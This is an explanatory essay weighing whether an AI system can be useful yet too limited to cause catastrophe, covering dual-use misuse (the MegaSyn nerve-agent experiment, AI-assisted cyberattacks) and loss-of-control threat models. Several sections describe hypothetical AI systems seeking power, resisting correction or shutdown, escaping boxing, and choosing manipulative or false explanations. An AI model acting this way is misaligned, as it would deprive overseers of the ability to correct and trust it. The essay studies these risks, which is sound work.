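# Can an AI Be General Enough to Be Useful and Too Limited to Cause Catastrophe?

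## The dilemma and the terms it is stated in

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can do many kinds of work are more valuable than systems that can do only one, especially if they can work without supervision. The same breadth, skill and independence could let such a system do enormous damage, or help a person do it. A developer who wants safety may therefore have to weaken a system, perhaps so much that it is no longer useful.

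Knowledge or skill that can serve both benign and harmful ends is usually called dual use, and existing AI products already provide it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) points out that systems that write working code also help people write malware, and that systems that summarise scientific papers might help someone plan an attack. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, which is information that attackers would want as much as the defenders trying to patch it.

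Whether the overlap amounts to a dilemma depends on what one means by a general system and what one counts as a catastrophe.

### Basic terms

Generality is the breadth of tasks that a system can do or quickly learn to do. Developers train a narrow system for one task or a small family of tasks, and have to retrain it for anything else. A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people can use for many different tasks, including some its developers never had in mind. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. The border between narrow and general-purpose is fuzzy. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because biologists can adapt such models to several jobs, such as finding where a small molecule will bind to a protein. The physicist Anthony Aguirre lists AlphaFold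 as narrow in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay against building smarter-than-human general systems. AlphaFold is broad for a molecular biology tool but does a very narrow range of tasks compared with a chatbot.

Aguirre argues that more general AI systems are harder to predict. Nobody can foresee the moves of a top chess program, but we know it will only play chess. With a general-purpose model, even the kinds of things it can do may be unexpected. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to produce text, and the model turned out to have abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended.

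Competence, which Aguirre calls intelligence, is how well a system performs within a given domain. It is uneven in current models, which do well on very hard tests but fail at some basic tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this unevenness "jagged".

Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. A passive system gives its user information to act on, while an agent takes actions itself, such as booking a flight or running a program, with varying amounts of human oversight.

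In misuse, a person uses an AI system to do harm. The key consideration is uplift, the extra ability to do harm that the person gains from the system over what other sources give. In loss of control, AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, uses a longer version of their definition, which covers cases where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The distinction matters in practice because an emergency team still has something to attempt when control can be regained.

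Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths, the collapse of vital systems or permanent loss of human control. A model that invents a court case has malfunctioned, and the error may be expensive, but the harm is far below that scale. Permanent loss of control does not have to mean extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* allows for irreversible outcomes that range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

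### Three properties that can come apart

Aguirre treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties, and a system can be high or low in each. Their initials spell AGI, which also stands for artificial general intelligence, a disputed term for AI about as broadly capable as a person. The table shows where some familiar systems fit.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
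|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | low | low | high |
| Robotic lawn mower | high | low | low |
| Small language model | low | high | low |
| Self-driving car better than any human driver (hypothetical) | high | low | high |
| Human being | high | high | high |

The car drives itself in traffic with more skill than any person, and it could kill someone. But the danger that it will escape human control is negligible, because it can only drive. It could not raise money, copy itself to another computer or talk an engineer out of switching it off.

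In the chapter *Engineering the future* of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre rates systems with only one of the three properties as the least troublesome. Systems with two have wider uses and carry more risk. As of March 2025, only humans combined all three, and Aguirre wants it to stay that way.

The scheme fits loss of control better than it fits misuse. A person who misuses a system supplies the autonomy, so the system doesn't need all three properties to be dangerous. A passive model that gives expert answers on every subject, including pathogens, has two of them, and an excellent but narrow tool for designing toxins has one. Aguirre concedes much of this. Someone who wants a new chemical weapon today has to find money, assemble a team of chemists and persuade them to do something plainly criminal. A capable and obedient AI system would remove those obstacles without acting on its own.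 To address that danger, Aguirre proposes controlling who gets access to powerful systems and restricting what developers release to the public, which is a different remedy from keeping the three properties apart.

The properties are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. General models began as assistants largely because they were not competent enough to be trusted with complex actions. As Aguirre notes, if every step of a 20-step task must go right, a model needs about 97% reliability at each step to succeed half the time. Once a model is that reliable, one of the main reasons for withholding autonomy no longer applies.

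### The safe window

A little notation makes the dilemma exact. Let x be a system that someone could actually build, complete with its safeguards and its rules about who may use it. Let u(x) be its usefulness for a stated purpose, and h(x) its hazard, the amount of catastrophic risk that it adds. A company or a government fixes a minimum usefulness U and a level of hazard H that it will not accept. A safe window exists if at least one buildable x satisfies

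u(x) ≥ U and h(x) < H.

The dilemma is the claim that no such x exists. It is always relative to a purpose, a tolerance for risk and a state of the art, so such an x may exist if U is lowered, H is raised or someone invents a better way to build systems. In practice nobody can measure h directly, so developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which they must strengthen safeguards or halt. The simplest argument that a system below such a level is safe is that it lacks the skill to cause the harm in question. This is called the inability argument.

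Here is an example with invented scores from 0 to 10. Suppose three abilities matter: general office skill g, weapons-relevant biology b, and autonomy a. Buyers care mostly about office skill, so

u = (3g + b + a) / 5.

Misuse runs through biology and loss of control runs through autonomy, and the hazard is whichever is worse:

h = max(b, a).

In this example, U is 6, H is 5, and four candidate systems have office skill of 2, 4, 6 and 8. In the one-ability case, a single underlying ability determines g, b and a, so all three are equal in any system developers can build. In the several-abilities case, developers can keep biology and autonomy at 3 or less while office skill rises.

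| System | Office skill g | u, one ability | h, one ability | u, several abilities | h, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4.8 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6.0 | 3 |

If the systems differ in only one ability, systems 1 and 2 are safe but not useful enough, while systems 3 and 4 are useful enough but too dangerous. Building something in between does not help, because it would need an ability of at least 6 to be useful enough and below 5 to be safe. The developer can choose the level of ability, but not the levels at which usefulness and danger begin. A single ability does not always rule out a system that is both safe and useful enough. If the job needed only a usefulness of 4, system 2 would do.

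With several abilities, system 4 is inside the window, because its usefulness is (24 + 3 + 3) / 5 = 6 and its hazard is 3. But its usefulness has fallen from 8, and system 3 is no longer good enough for the job.

The window can close again if the purpose changes. A vaccine laboratory might value biology three times as much as office skill or autonomy, so that u = (g + 3b + a) / 5. For u to reach 6, g + 3b + a must be at least 30. But biology and autonomy must both stay below 5, which keeps 3b + a below 20, and office skill cannot exceed 10, so the sum is always below 30. With the same H and the same technology, the office can buy a safe system that is useful enough for its work, but the laboratory cannot.

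Real systems presumably fall somewhere between the two cases. Yudkowsky argues in *Limited AGI* (2017) that they are closer to the first than people tend to assume, because skill in a particular domain often derives from a more general architecture. An AGI would not have separate handcrafted modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its designers could not simply set its skill in each to a different level.

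To include this in the example, suppose biology and autonomy can lag behind office skill by at most k points. Since both have to stay below 5, office skill has to stay below 5 + k, and usefulness therefore stays below (3(5 + k) + 5 + 5) / 5, which is 5 + 0.6k. For a usefulness of 6 to be possible, k has to be greater than 5/3, so a lag of 1.7 points out of 10 would be enough. That number applies only to this example, but in general the dangerous skills need not be independent of the useful ones, as long as they lag far enough behind. Experiments can test how far behind developers can keep them.

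### A strong claim and a weak one

Two claims are easily confused here. The strong claim is that the same properties make a system both an AGI and dangerous, so any change that removes the danger also means the system is no longer an AGI. If this is true, setting U at "AGI" and H below the danger that AGI brings rules out a window in advance. The weak claim is that usefulness and hazard usually rise together, which allows for exceptions and gives a reason to look for them.

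Aguirre comes close to the strong claim, suggesting that when many people think of AGI, both its value and its risks, they have in mind the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. The observation about code and malware in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports only the weak claim.

The strong claim also needs more than the three properties. Every competent adult has all three, yet very few adults endanger a civilisation. Aguirre supplies some of what is missing. "Full" AGI, in the essay's sense, matches or beats top experts at essentially every cognitive task, which no human does, and people can copy software and run it faster than a brain. The strong claim depends on whether such extras are part of the meaning of AGI or merely tend to come with it. Even if the claim is true, it rules out an AI that is useful but too limited to cause catastrophe only for purposes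 that require an AGI.

### Earlier versions of the problem

Worries of this kind predate today's chatbots. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the Oracle AI, a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. This design withholds autonomy from a machine that might be far more intelligent than its users. Armstrong et al. concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

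Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) states the dilemma in nearly its present form. One chapter divides methods of controlling a superintelligent system into those that limit its capabilities and those that shape its motivations. One way to limit capabilities is "stunting", such as giving the system slow hardware, less memory, or a restricted diet of data. According to Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a developer who stunts the system too much gets another dumb piece of software, while one who stunts it too little gets a system that can overcome its handicaps. In the notation above, too much stunting leaves u below U. Too little stunting is a subtler failure than starting with h above H, because in Bostrom's account h may start below H and rise after the designer sets it.

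Bostrom also doubted that restricting a system's data would work, though this seems the cleanest form of stunting. Even if a system receives only facts about peptide chemistry, those facts may imply others about the wider world or have unnoticed relevance to other fields, and a sufficiently intelligent system might work out a good deal by pure reasoning. He was also sceptical of "boxing", which cuts a system off from the world. Even a system that can only answer yes or no over a teletype could manipulate the person reading its answers. These arguments concern a superintelligence and rest on reasoning, not experiments. They do not show that limits fail on weaker systems, which might be unable to exploit such gaps.

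*Superintelligence 13*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, asked whether it would be easier or harder to stunt an AI by the right amount if it had many capabilities at different levels. One reader thought it would be harder, comparing it to stimulant drugs, which speed up the whole mind and disrupt some of its parts. Another thought that having more capabilities to adjust would make a good setting easier to find, and proposed a blacklist of forbidden subjects, including programming. Someone objected that understanding structure is probably integral to general intelligence, so banning structured programming languages might be impossible. Yudkowsky's point about cars and planes is the same, and nobody in the discussion had a system to test it on.

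The example suggests where to look for a window. Developers can try to separate the skills by training a model to be good at the useful ones while the dangerous ones lag. They can remove dangerous knowledge by filtering the training text or suppressing the knowledge afterwards, though this does not help the vaccine laboratory. Restricting access might help it. Under trusted access, vetted users get abilities that the developer blocks for everyone else, so one model counts as two different x's with two different hazards. Withholding autonomy, so that a person approves each action, lowers a and leaves b unchanged. Finally, developers can limit effort, with designs that pursue a task only up to a point or that avoid large side effects. Yudkowsky describes the aim as not running a dangerous search at all, rather than running it and making sure that it returns the right answer.

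## What catastrophic harm requires of a system

How much capability a developer must remove from a system to make it safe depends on which catastrophe the developer wants to prevent. A person who sets out to spread a disease already has a motive and can do physical work, and may want help with only part of the job. An AI system acting against everyone's wishes would have no such person helping it, so it would need more abilities of its own.

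*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, which today means more than 800 million people, but leaves humanity able to recover. It classifies the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential risk, a worse category. The real incidents described below fall far short of either. They are evidence of what AI systems can do, but a separate argument is needed to show that those capabilities could lead to mass harm.

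| Route | Abilities the harm requires | What a human user can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapon | Choosing or designing a harmful agent, producing it, releasing it | Intent, money, premises, laboratory work, sometimes most of the expertise |
| Large cyberattack | Finding and exploiting weaknesses, moving through networks, sustaining the attack across many targets | Intent, choice of targets, ready-made tools, computers |
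| Loss of control | Understanding the world, planning, excelling at something that confers power, resisting correction | Nothing on purpose, though people may hand over accounts, money and permissions |

### Biological weapons

Much of the work behind a biological weapon is manual laboratory work, which a chatbot can advise on but cannot do. How much the AI has to contribute therefore depends on who is using it. A trained biologist with bad intentions may lack only a design. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that such a person needs only a model with powerful biological capabilities, not an AGI. The article compares such models to a toddler with a gun and says that many organisations are already building them.

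A novice lacks much more, and would benefit from something like a tutor who can answer questions from several fields and notice mistakes. General-purpose models have the breadth this requires. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help is a weaker result than finding it, but the companies were still worried about models well short of AGI.

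The clearest demonstration with a narrow system comes from chemistry. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with MegaSyn, a program that a small drug company used to propose new medicines. The company normally used toxicity data to steer the program away from harmful molecules. In the experiment, its researchers instead had it look for toxic molecules resembling the nerve agent VX. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the program came up with 40,000 substances in under six hours on a 2015 Mac, including VX itself, other known chemical weapons and many apparently new compounds. Urbina told the magazine that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

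MegaSyn's narrowness gave no protection because the same skill made it both useful and dangerous. A program that can predict toxicity well enough to avoid toxic molecules can also be used to find them. In the notation of the safe window, making the program better at its legitimate job raises both u and h, even if it can do little else.

The experiment is weaker evidence of catastrophic risk. The toxicity figures are a computer model's predictions. Known weapons appeared among the results, which suggests that the predictions have some validity, but also means that an attacker already had known poisons to choose from, so the added danger may be small. The attacker would still have to make the chemical, and because a chemical does not reproduce, killing hundreds of millions of people with one would take an enormous quantity.

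Specialised biological design models are more worrying than MegaSyn because a pathogen can reproduce, though it is hard to say how much more. The 2025 results concerned general-purpose models and novices, whereas a design model mainly helps someone who can already judge its proposals and carry them out in a laboratory. It might help that person a great deal even if it cannot hold a conversation. So even if novices gained nothing from a design model, that would be poor evidence that the model is safe. Skill at designing useful proteins also does not prove that a model can design a pathogen.

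### Large cyberattacks

Almost all of the work in a cyberattack happens on computers, so an AI system could in principle do nearly all of it once a person has set the goal. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the annual review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes roughly this division of labour. The agency thinks AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster, more efficient and able to operate on a larger scale.

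On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers had combined agent software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with access bought from illegal resellers. This made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the NCSC noted that the attackers relied on weaknesses defenders already knew about, and that the software gave a typical attacker no new capability.

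Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, had made a similar point three weeks earlier. He warned that incidents might surge because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws at enormous scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Defenders were finding the flaws too. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in a single month.

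The autumn attacks show that an attacker does not need a frontier model, let alone an AGI. The attackers used cheap open models, which are less capable than frontier models but still mostly general-purpose, and specialized them by connecting them to hacking software. The attacks therefore do not prove that narrow AI is enough. It is less clear how well a system would do if it knew nothing except hacking. Some breadth probably helps, because a break-in can involve reading documentation, writing code and deceiving employees.

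The lack of novelty may not last, either. On 1 December the agency published a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, which contained no planted flaw for them to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Attackers with cheap models can do a lot of damage with old weaknesses, but the best models seem to extend what attackers can do.

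Speed and persistence affect whether such attacks could become catastrophic, because a large attack can consist of thousands of ordinary ones at once. The NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Losing power or water could kill people, but to affect a tenth of humanity, the failures would have to spread across many countries and outlast attempts at repair, and nothing the agency described in the autumn came close to that.

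### Loss of control

The damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown is passive, since even radioactive contamination spreads without trying to. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts this with an AI system that has its own objectives. Such a system may resist correction, because more power would help with almost any objective and being switched off would usually prevent it from succeeding. A system that doesn't seek power can still do harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people intervene.

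Carlsmith is concerned with systems that meet three conditions:

- Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or military and political strategy.
- Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world.
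- Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, makes plans, but its model of the world covers only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not count as an agentic planner if it isn't using the plan to pursue a goal. Even a self-driving car that drove better than every human would lack strategic awareness, which explains why nobody expects it to escape. A system that met all three conditions could work out about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. It could then use the answers in its plans.

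Transformer's article assumes that loss of control requires an AGI, but Carlsmith disagrees. Advanced capability requires skill at only some powerful tasks, and many smaller systems working together could provide it. Strategic awareness does require breadth, though more of understanding than of skill. A system has to know a fair amount about computers, institutions and people to see what a shutdown would mean, but it doesn't have to be able to do a lawyer's or biologist's job.

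Specialisation should therefore help more with loss of control than with misuse. Carlsmith imagines a system that is skilled at one kind of scientific research but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy. It seems much less dangerous than a system with all those skills, and about as useful for curing cancer. If someone could build it, it might be inside the safe window for cancer research. But the choice of speciality matters, because a system that excelled at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread widely with few other skills. Several well-coordinated specialised systems could also behave like one general agent.

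Grey and Segerie's list of dangerous capabilities includes agency and situational awareness, which roughly match the conditions of planning and strategic awareness. It also includes deception and autonomous replication, more specific skills that would help a system hide its intentions and survive attempts to remove it. Power-seeking is on the list too, though it is more a tendency than a skill, since a system might be able to seize power without being inclined to.

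Carlsmith's conditions are closer to necessary than to sufficient, because a system could meet them without having bad objectives, and people might still be able to contain it. Carlsmith knows of no good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient, and doubts that one exists. The full argument for catastrophe also needs the premises that people will have strong incentives to build such systems, that making them safe will be much harder than making them attractive to use, and that failures will grow until humanity is permanently disempowered. Weighing all of this, Carlsmith put the chance of such an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% in 2021, and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

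### General intelligence as a danger in itself

Carlsmith attributes the danger to capable systems with the wrong objectives. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) attributes it to general intelligence itself, so even an AGI with good objectives would carry the risk.

Klotz's argument starts from evolution. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything like general intelligence. The species that survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago tended to be small, with flexible diets, and researchers have not found that cleverness helped. Klotz also cites research showing that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

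Klotz then proposes an "existential risk paradox": general intelligence appears to be the only survival strategy evolution has produced that threatens the species that has it. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture, and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. On this view the speed is no accident, because the same reasoning produced both quantum physics and the bomb, and every major capability that intelligence confers brings a matching danger. An AGI acting in the physical world would inherit the problem, perhaps on a much shorter timescale.

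Much of this evidence about animals does not apply to machines. Pregnancy, litter size and the diet that got a small mammal through an asteroid winter have no bearing on what an AI system might do. General intelligence of the human kind has also arisen only once, so nobody can tell how much of the danger comes from intelligence and how much from rivalry between states, or from a culture that lets each generation build on the last. Klotz admits that the analogy is imperfect, and that a species able to pass on knowledge about its own risks might learn to manage them.

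The outcomes also differ. Klotz asks whether a species survives the consequences of its own intelligence, while the usual worry about AI is that one kind of being will harm another. A species can survive and still harm others. Cyanobacteria, one of Klotz's examples of extraordinary persistence, have no intelligence and are still thriving, but they filled the early atmosphere with oxygen, which was poisonous to many other microbes alive at the time.

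Klotz's argument also contains a tension. Klotz treats intelligence as a judgement about how a system behaves in particular situations, and explicitly not as a fixed property of the system. If that is right, the danger should also depend on the situation, including what the system can reach and who can stop it. Yet Klotz calls the danger structural and expects it in any artificial system with "genuine general intelligence and real-world agency". Much of that danger comes from agency, which developers can restrict without making a system any less intelligent.

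The point about dual use does apply to AI, because a very capable problem-solver can solve harmful problems whether it runs on neurons or chips. Klotz argues that nobody has a principled account of how to keep the benefits of general intelligence without the dangers, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to build AGI. It is reasonable to ask them to show that a safe window exists, but this demand does not prove that there isn't one.

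### Power and intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that the harm a system can do depends more on its power than on its intelligence. A highly intelligent system can do little damage if nobody has connected it to anything important, and they think institutions are slow to make such connections. Adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind what the technology can do. They regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk and would rather strengthen defences where harm would occur than restrict the models.

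The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports part of this view with a different argument. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) argues that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He thinks powerful people mostly owe their position to authority and to the trust that leads others to work with them. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. Patel does not conclude that AI is harmless, however. Britain had many people like Trevithick and built an empire, and he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways.

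The autumn's cyberattacks fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view fairly well. If attackers mostly exploit familiar weaknesses, defenders can fix them, and in December the NCSC advised exposing less to the internet and installing patches within hours. Biological threats are harder to defend against because nobody can protect a whole population from a new disease that quickly.

A skilled system might take more power than people gave it. Carlsmith illustrates this with a contractor called Bob, whose client pays him for his work but does not give him access to the company's bank account. This works even if Bob is selfish, as long as he is bad at hacking. If he is good enough at it, he has access anyway, and the client may not know. A less capable Bob also has more reason to cooperate, since he would gain little by cheating. Limits on a system's access therefore work only while its skill is limited,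 or while defences improve as fast as its skill does.

One reader replied to Patel that human societies divide understanding and authority among different people. For example, a great physicist may be bad at politics, and a politician may not know what physics makes possible. Thousands of copies of one AI model could combine both kinds of ability and work together. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay responding to Narayanan and Kapoor, allows that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but disputes that AI is therefore an ordinary tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs.

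Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that most researchers who discuss takeover try to show that AI systems could seize vast power. They have given less attention to the further argument needed to show that humans would lose their power as a result.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem mostly right about systems of modest skill, where the damage a system can do by itself depends largely on what people connect it to. As a system becomes more skilled, the power it has been granted becomes a poorer guide to the power it could get. Their view is also less reassuring about misuse, because a human attacker can supply a laboratory, money or access that nobody has granted to the AI.

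### Where generality is necessary

A biological attack does not require a general system, though breadth makes a model much more useful to a novice. The same is probably true of large cyberattacks, where breadth lets a system do more of the user's work. Loss of control does require some generality, because the system needs a broad understanding of the world. It also needs the ability to plan, enough autonomy to act on its plans, and great skill at something that gives it power. Expert ability in every field would increase the danger but isn't necessary.

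The danger in misuse comes from particular skills, which a narrow system can have and a broad one might lack. Misuse is therefore a poor fit for the strong claim that the properties that make a system an AGI are the ones that make it dangerous. An AI that could teach, program and do almost any office job, but knew no more virology than a schoolchild, would be little help to a bioterrorist. Many people would still call it general, although it would fail Aguirre's test of matching top experts at essentially everything.

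The strong claim is more plausible for loss of control, since Carlsmith's conditions require much of what Aguirre means by AGI. So giving up generality would protect a developer fairly well against losing control of a system, although a system could meet every condition and remain safe because its objectives were good or people could contain it. Giving up generality would do much less to prevent misuse, since MegaSyn was already narrow.

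## Why useful systems are built general and autonomous

Generality and autonomy both save a great deal of money and effort, which makes either hard to give up. People have argued since at least 2012 about whether developers could settle for less of either.

### What breadth saves

Training a model is expensive, but putting it to one more use is cheap. Suppose a general-purpose model costs $500 million to train and $10,000 to fit to each new task, while a narrow system costs $1 million per task to build from scratch. (These figures are invented.) If G is the cost of training, a the cost of fitting the model to a task and s the cost of a narrow system, then for n tasks the general model is cheaper when

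G + na < ns, which means n > G / (s − a).

Here that is just over 505 tasks. For 10,000 tasks, the general model costs $600 million in total, and the narrow systems cost $10 billion.

The calculation leaves out the cost of running the systems, which favours specialists. A large general model does more computation for each request than a small program built for the job. If the specialist saves 0.9 cents per request, it recovers its extra $990,000 cost after 110 million requests. So it makes sense to build specialists for a few tasks people do constantly, and use a general model for the many tasks that come up less often.

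Breadth can also make a system better at each task, because skills transfer. Even a task as specific as translation can require broader knowledge. In the sentence "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big," the French word for "it" is masculine if it means the trophy and feminine if it means the suitcase. To choose correctly, the translator needs to know that an object must be smaller than the suitcase it goes in. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues at length that nobody needs a general agent, but it accepts that extensive knowledge of the world can improve translation.

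The developer of a narrow system also has to decide in advance what it is for. Users of a general-purpose model can ask for things its developer didn't anticipate, such as a letter in Portuguese to a landlord about a broken boiler. Nobody would commission a program for that, but there are a great many requests like it.

Finally, real jobs require a mix of skills. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the announcement of an assistant called Dots, gives the example of a television that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The assistant notices, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The task involves tracking purchases, searching shops, interpreting a policy and writing to a company. Separate programs could do each part, but the user would have to carry the results from one to the next, which might be as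 much work as claiming the refund without them.

### What supervision costs

A taxi passenger who had to approve every turn would more or less be driving. A driverless taxi also has to brake before anyone could give it permission.

In slower work, the main drawback of supervision is delay. If an AI system takes 10 seconds over each step of a 50-step task and a person takes a minute to approve each one, the task takes about 58 minutes with approval and about 8 without. If a better model needs only one second per step and approval still takes a minute, the supervised task takes about 51 minutes and the unsupervised one takes 50 seconds. Supervision then makes the work 61 times slower, up from 7 times with the earlier model.

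Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person accounts for a fraction p of the time a job takes, speeding up the rest can make the job at most 1/p times faster. A trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision can at most double its speed by speeding up everything else, which would be a severe disadvantage against competitors with no overseer.

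Supervision is still worth the effort if the supervisor catches enough mistakes. Gwern uses chess to show how this can change. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later, players left most of the game to the programs and picked among their suggestions. By around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But chess is an unusually favourable case for removing the human, because the rules define winning exactly and a bad move harms only the player.

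### Tool AI

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of the institute where Yudkowsky worked on the theory of safe AI. One of his objections was that the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent.

His example was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than a person can, but it only considers possible routes, scores them and displays the best one. A user who doesn't like the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. Karnofsky thought an AGI could work in the same way, and described the difference as one of instructions:

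- A tool calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. It then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences of A and some good alternatives.
- An agent does the same calculation and then carries out A.

If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, they can choose which of the two to build. Karnofsky believed this was possible with nearly all modern software and would probably be possible with AGI. A tool of this kind would have no goal of its own and so no reason to trick anyone. One objection is that a tool must act to gather data. Karnofsky answered it by treating the data set D as fixed. The system could recommend collecting more data, and people could stop reviewing particular kinds of data collection once they had seen that these worked as intended. Later proposals for non-agentic AI, such as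 Scientist AI, pursue a similar aim by different means.

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, doubted that such a tool would be safe or that people would settle for it. On safety, he argued that problems arise when someone tries to turn the English phrase "just make suggestions" into mathematics. A system good enough to be worth consulting will often give answers that its users can't check. For instance, it might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and they would have to trust its prediction of how the protein folds. The designers could require explanations that people understand and accept, but then the system is choosing its words for their effect on the reader. If it also scores those effects by how good the final outcome is, a false explanation that leads to a better outcome can score higher than a true one.

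This worry depends on what exactly the system maximises. Compare two rules:

- Choose the action A with the highest expected P, if the user does A.
- Choose the message m with the highest expected P, if the user reads m.

Only the rule about messages rewards manipulation. A system that follows the rule about actions gains nothing by making its advice more persuasive, because it is scored as if the user will take the advice. Drexler replies in essentially the same way that a system can optimise advice without optimising people's acceptance of it. But he also warns that competition may favour systems with perversely appealing messages. A company that trains its assistant on customers' approval moves some way towards the rule about messages, even if it doesn't intend to.

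Yudkowsky's commercial point has held up better than his technical one, or at least it is easier to test. Karnofsky had said that software normally works as a tool. Yudkowsky replied that people get this impression because they notice the software they interact with. Computers reallocate memory, cars change their fuel mix, and factory robots move without a person approving each action. Human advice usually costs too much or adds too little. AI researchers in 2012 were already more excited about self-driving cars than about better maps.

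If the two steps are separable, as Karnofsky claims, a programmer can replace "carry out A" with "display A", but somebody else can change it back. Tool AI is therefore a lasting protection only if people keep choosing it. Karnofsky answered that a developer reckless enough to release an agent in a race for power wouldn't bother with the institute's safety theory either, so the remedy would be to stop such developers. That is a fair reply to the institute, but in making it he concedes that the design alone won't give lasting protection.

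### Choosing data and computations

Gwern's essay gives another reason to expect agents to win, which is that they will be more intelligent. A system that can choose what to look at, how long to think and which experiment to run will learn faster than one that only processes what it receives.

Part of this has a short proof. An agent can always report its conclusions without acting, and then it does as well as a tool. When acting helps, it does better. So the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when not to act.

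The essay gives many examples of the advantage. Neural networks improved greatly when designers let them concentrate computation on the relevant parts of an input, a technique called attention. A clinical trial that adjusts as results come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need. Queues get much shorter if each arrival compares two randomly chosen queues and joins the shorter one, and comparing more than two adds little further gain.

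But many of these examples involve agency only in a weak sense. A network that decides which words of a sentence to focus on isn't sending emails or spending money. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that the field has no standard definition of an agent and that leading companies emphasise different things. OpenAI's definition emphasises accomplishing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasises models directing their own processes and use of tools. A research assistant that picks its own reading, runs calculations and hands over a report fits Anthropic's definition well, but it has little autonomy in the sense that matters here, because a person still decides what to do with the report. Most of what Gwern shows about intelligence applies to that assistant.

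The proof also compares only usefulness. In the notation of the safe window, it shows that the best agent's u is at least as high as the best tool's, but it leaves out h, so a buyer who cares about accidents could still rationally prefer the tool.

Gwern's economic argument is the stronger of the two. People ultimately want a task done, not just instructions for doing it. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of agents, but argues that the economic pressure to use them will always exist.

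### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler proposes comprehensive AI services (CAIS) as a way to get the benefits of general intelligence without a general agent. He suggests thinking of AI as a set of services produced by research and development. Each service performs some task, and one of those tasks is developing new services. Once AI can do that, people can get a system for almost any purpose on request, and the collection is as general as an AGI even though no single service has to be.

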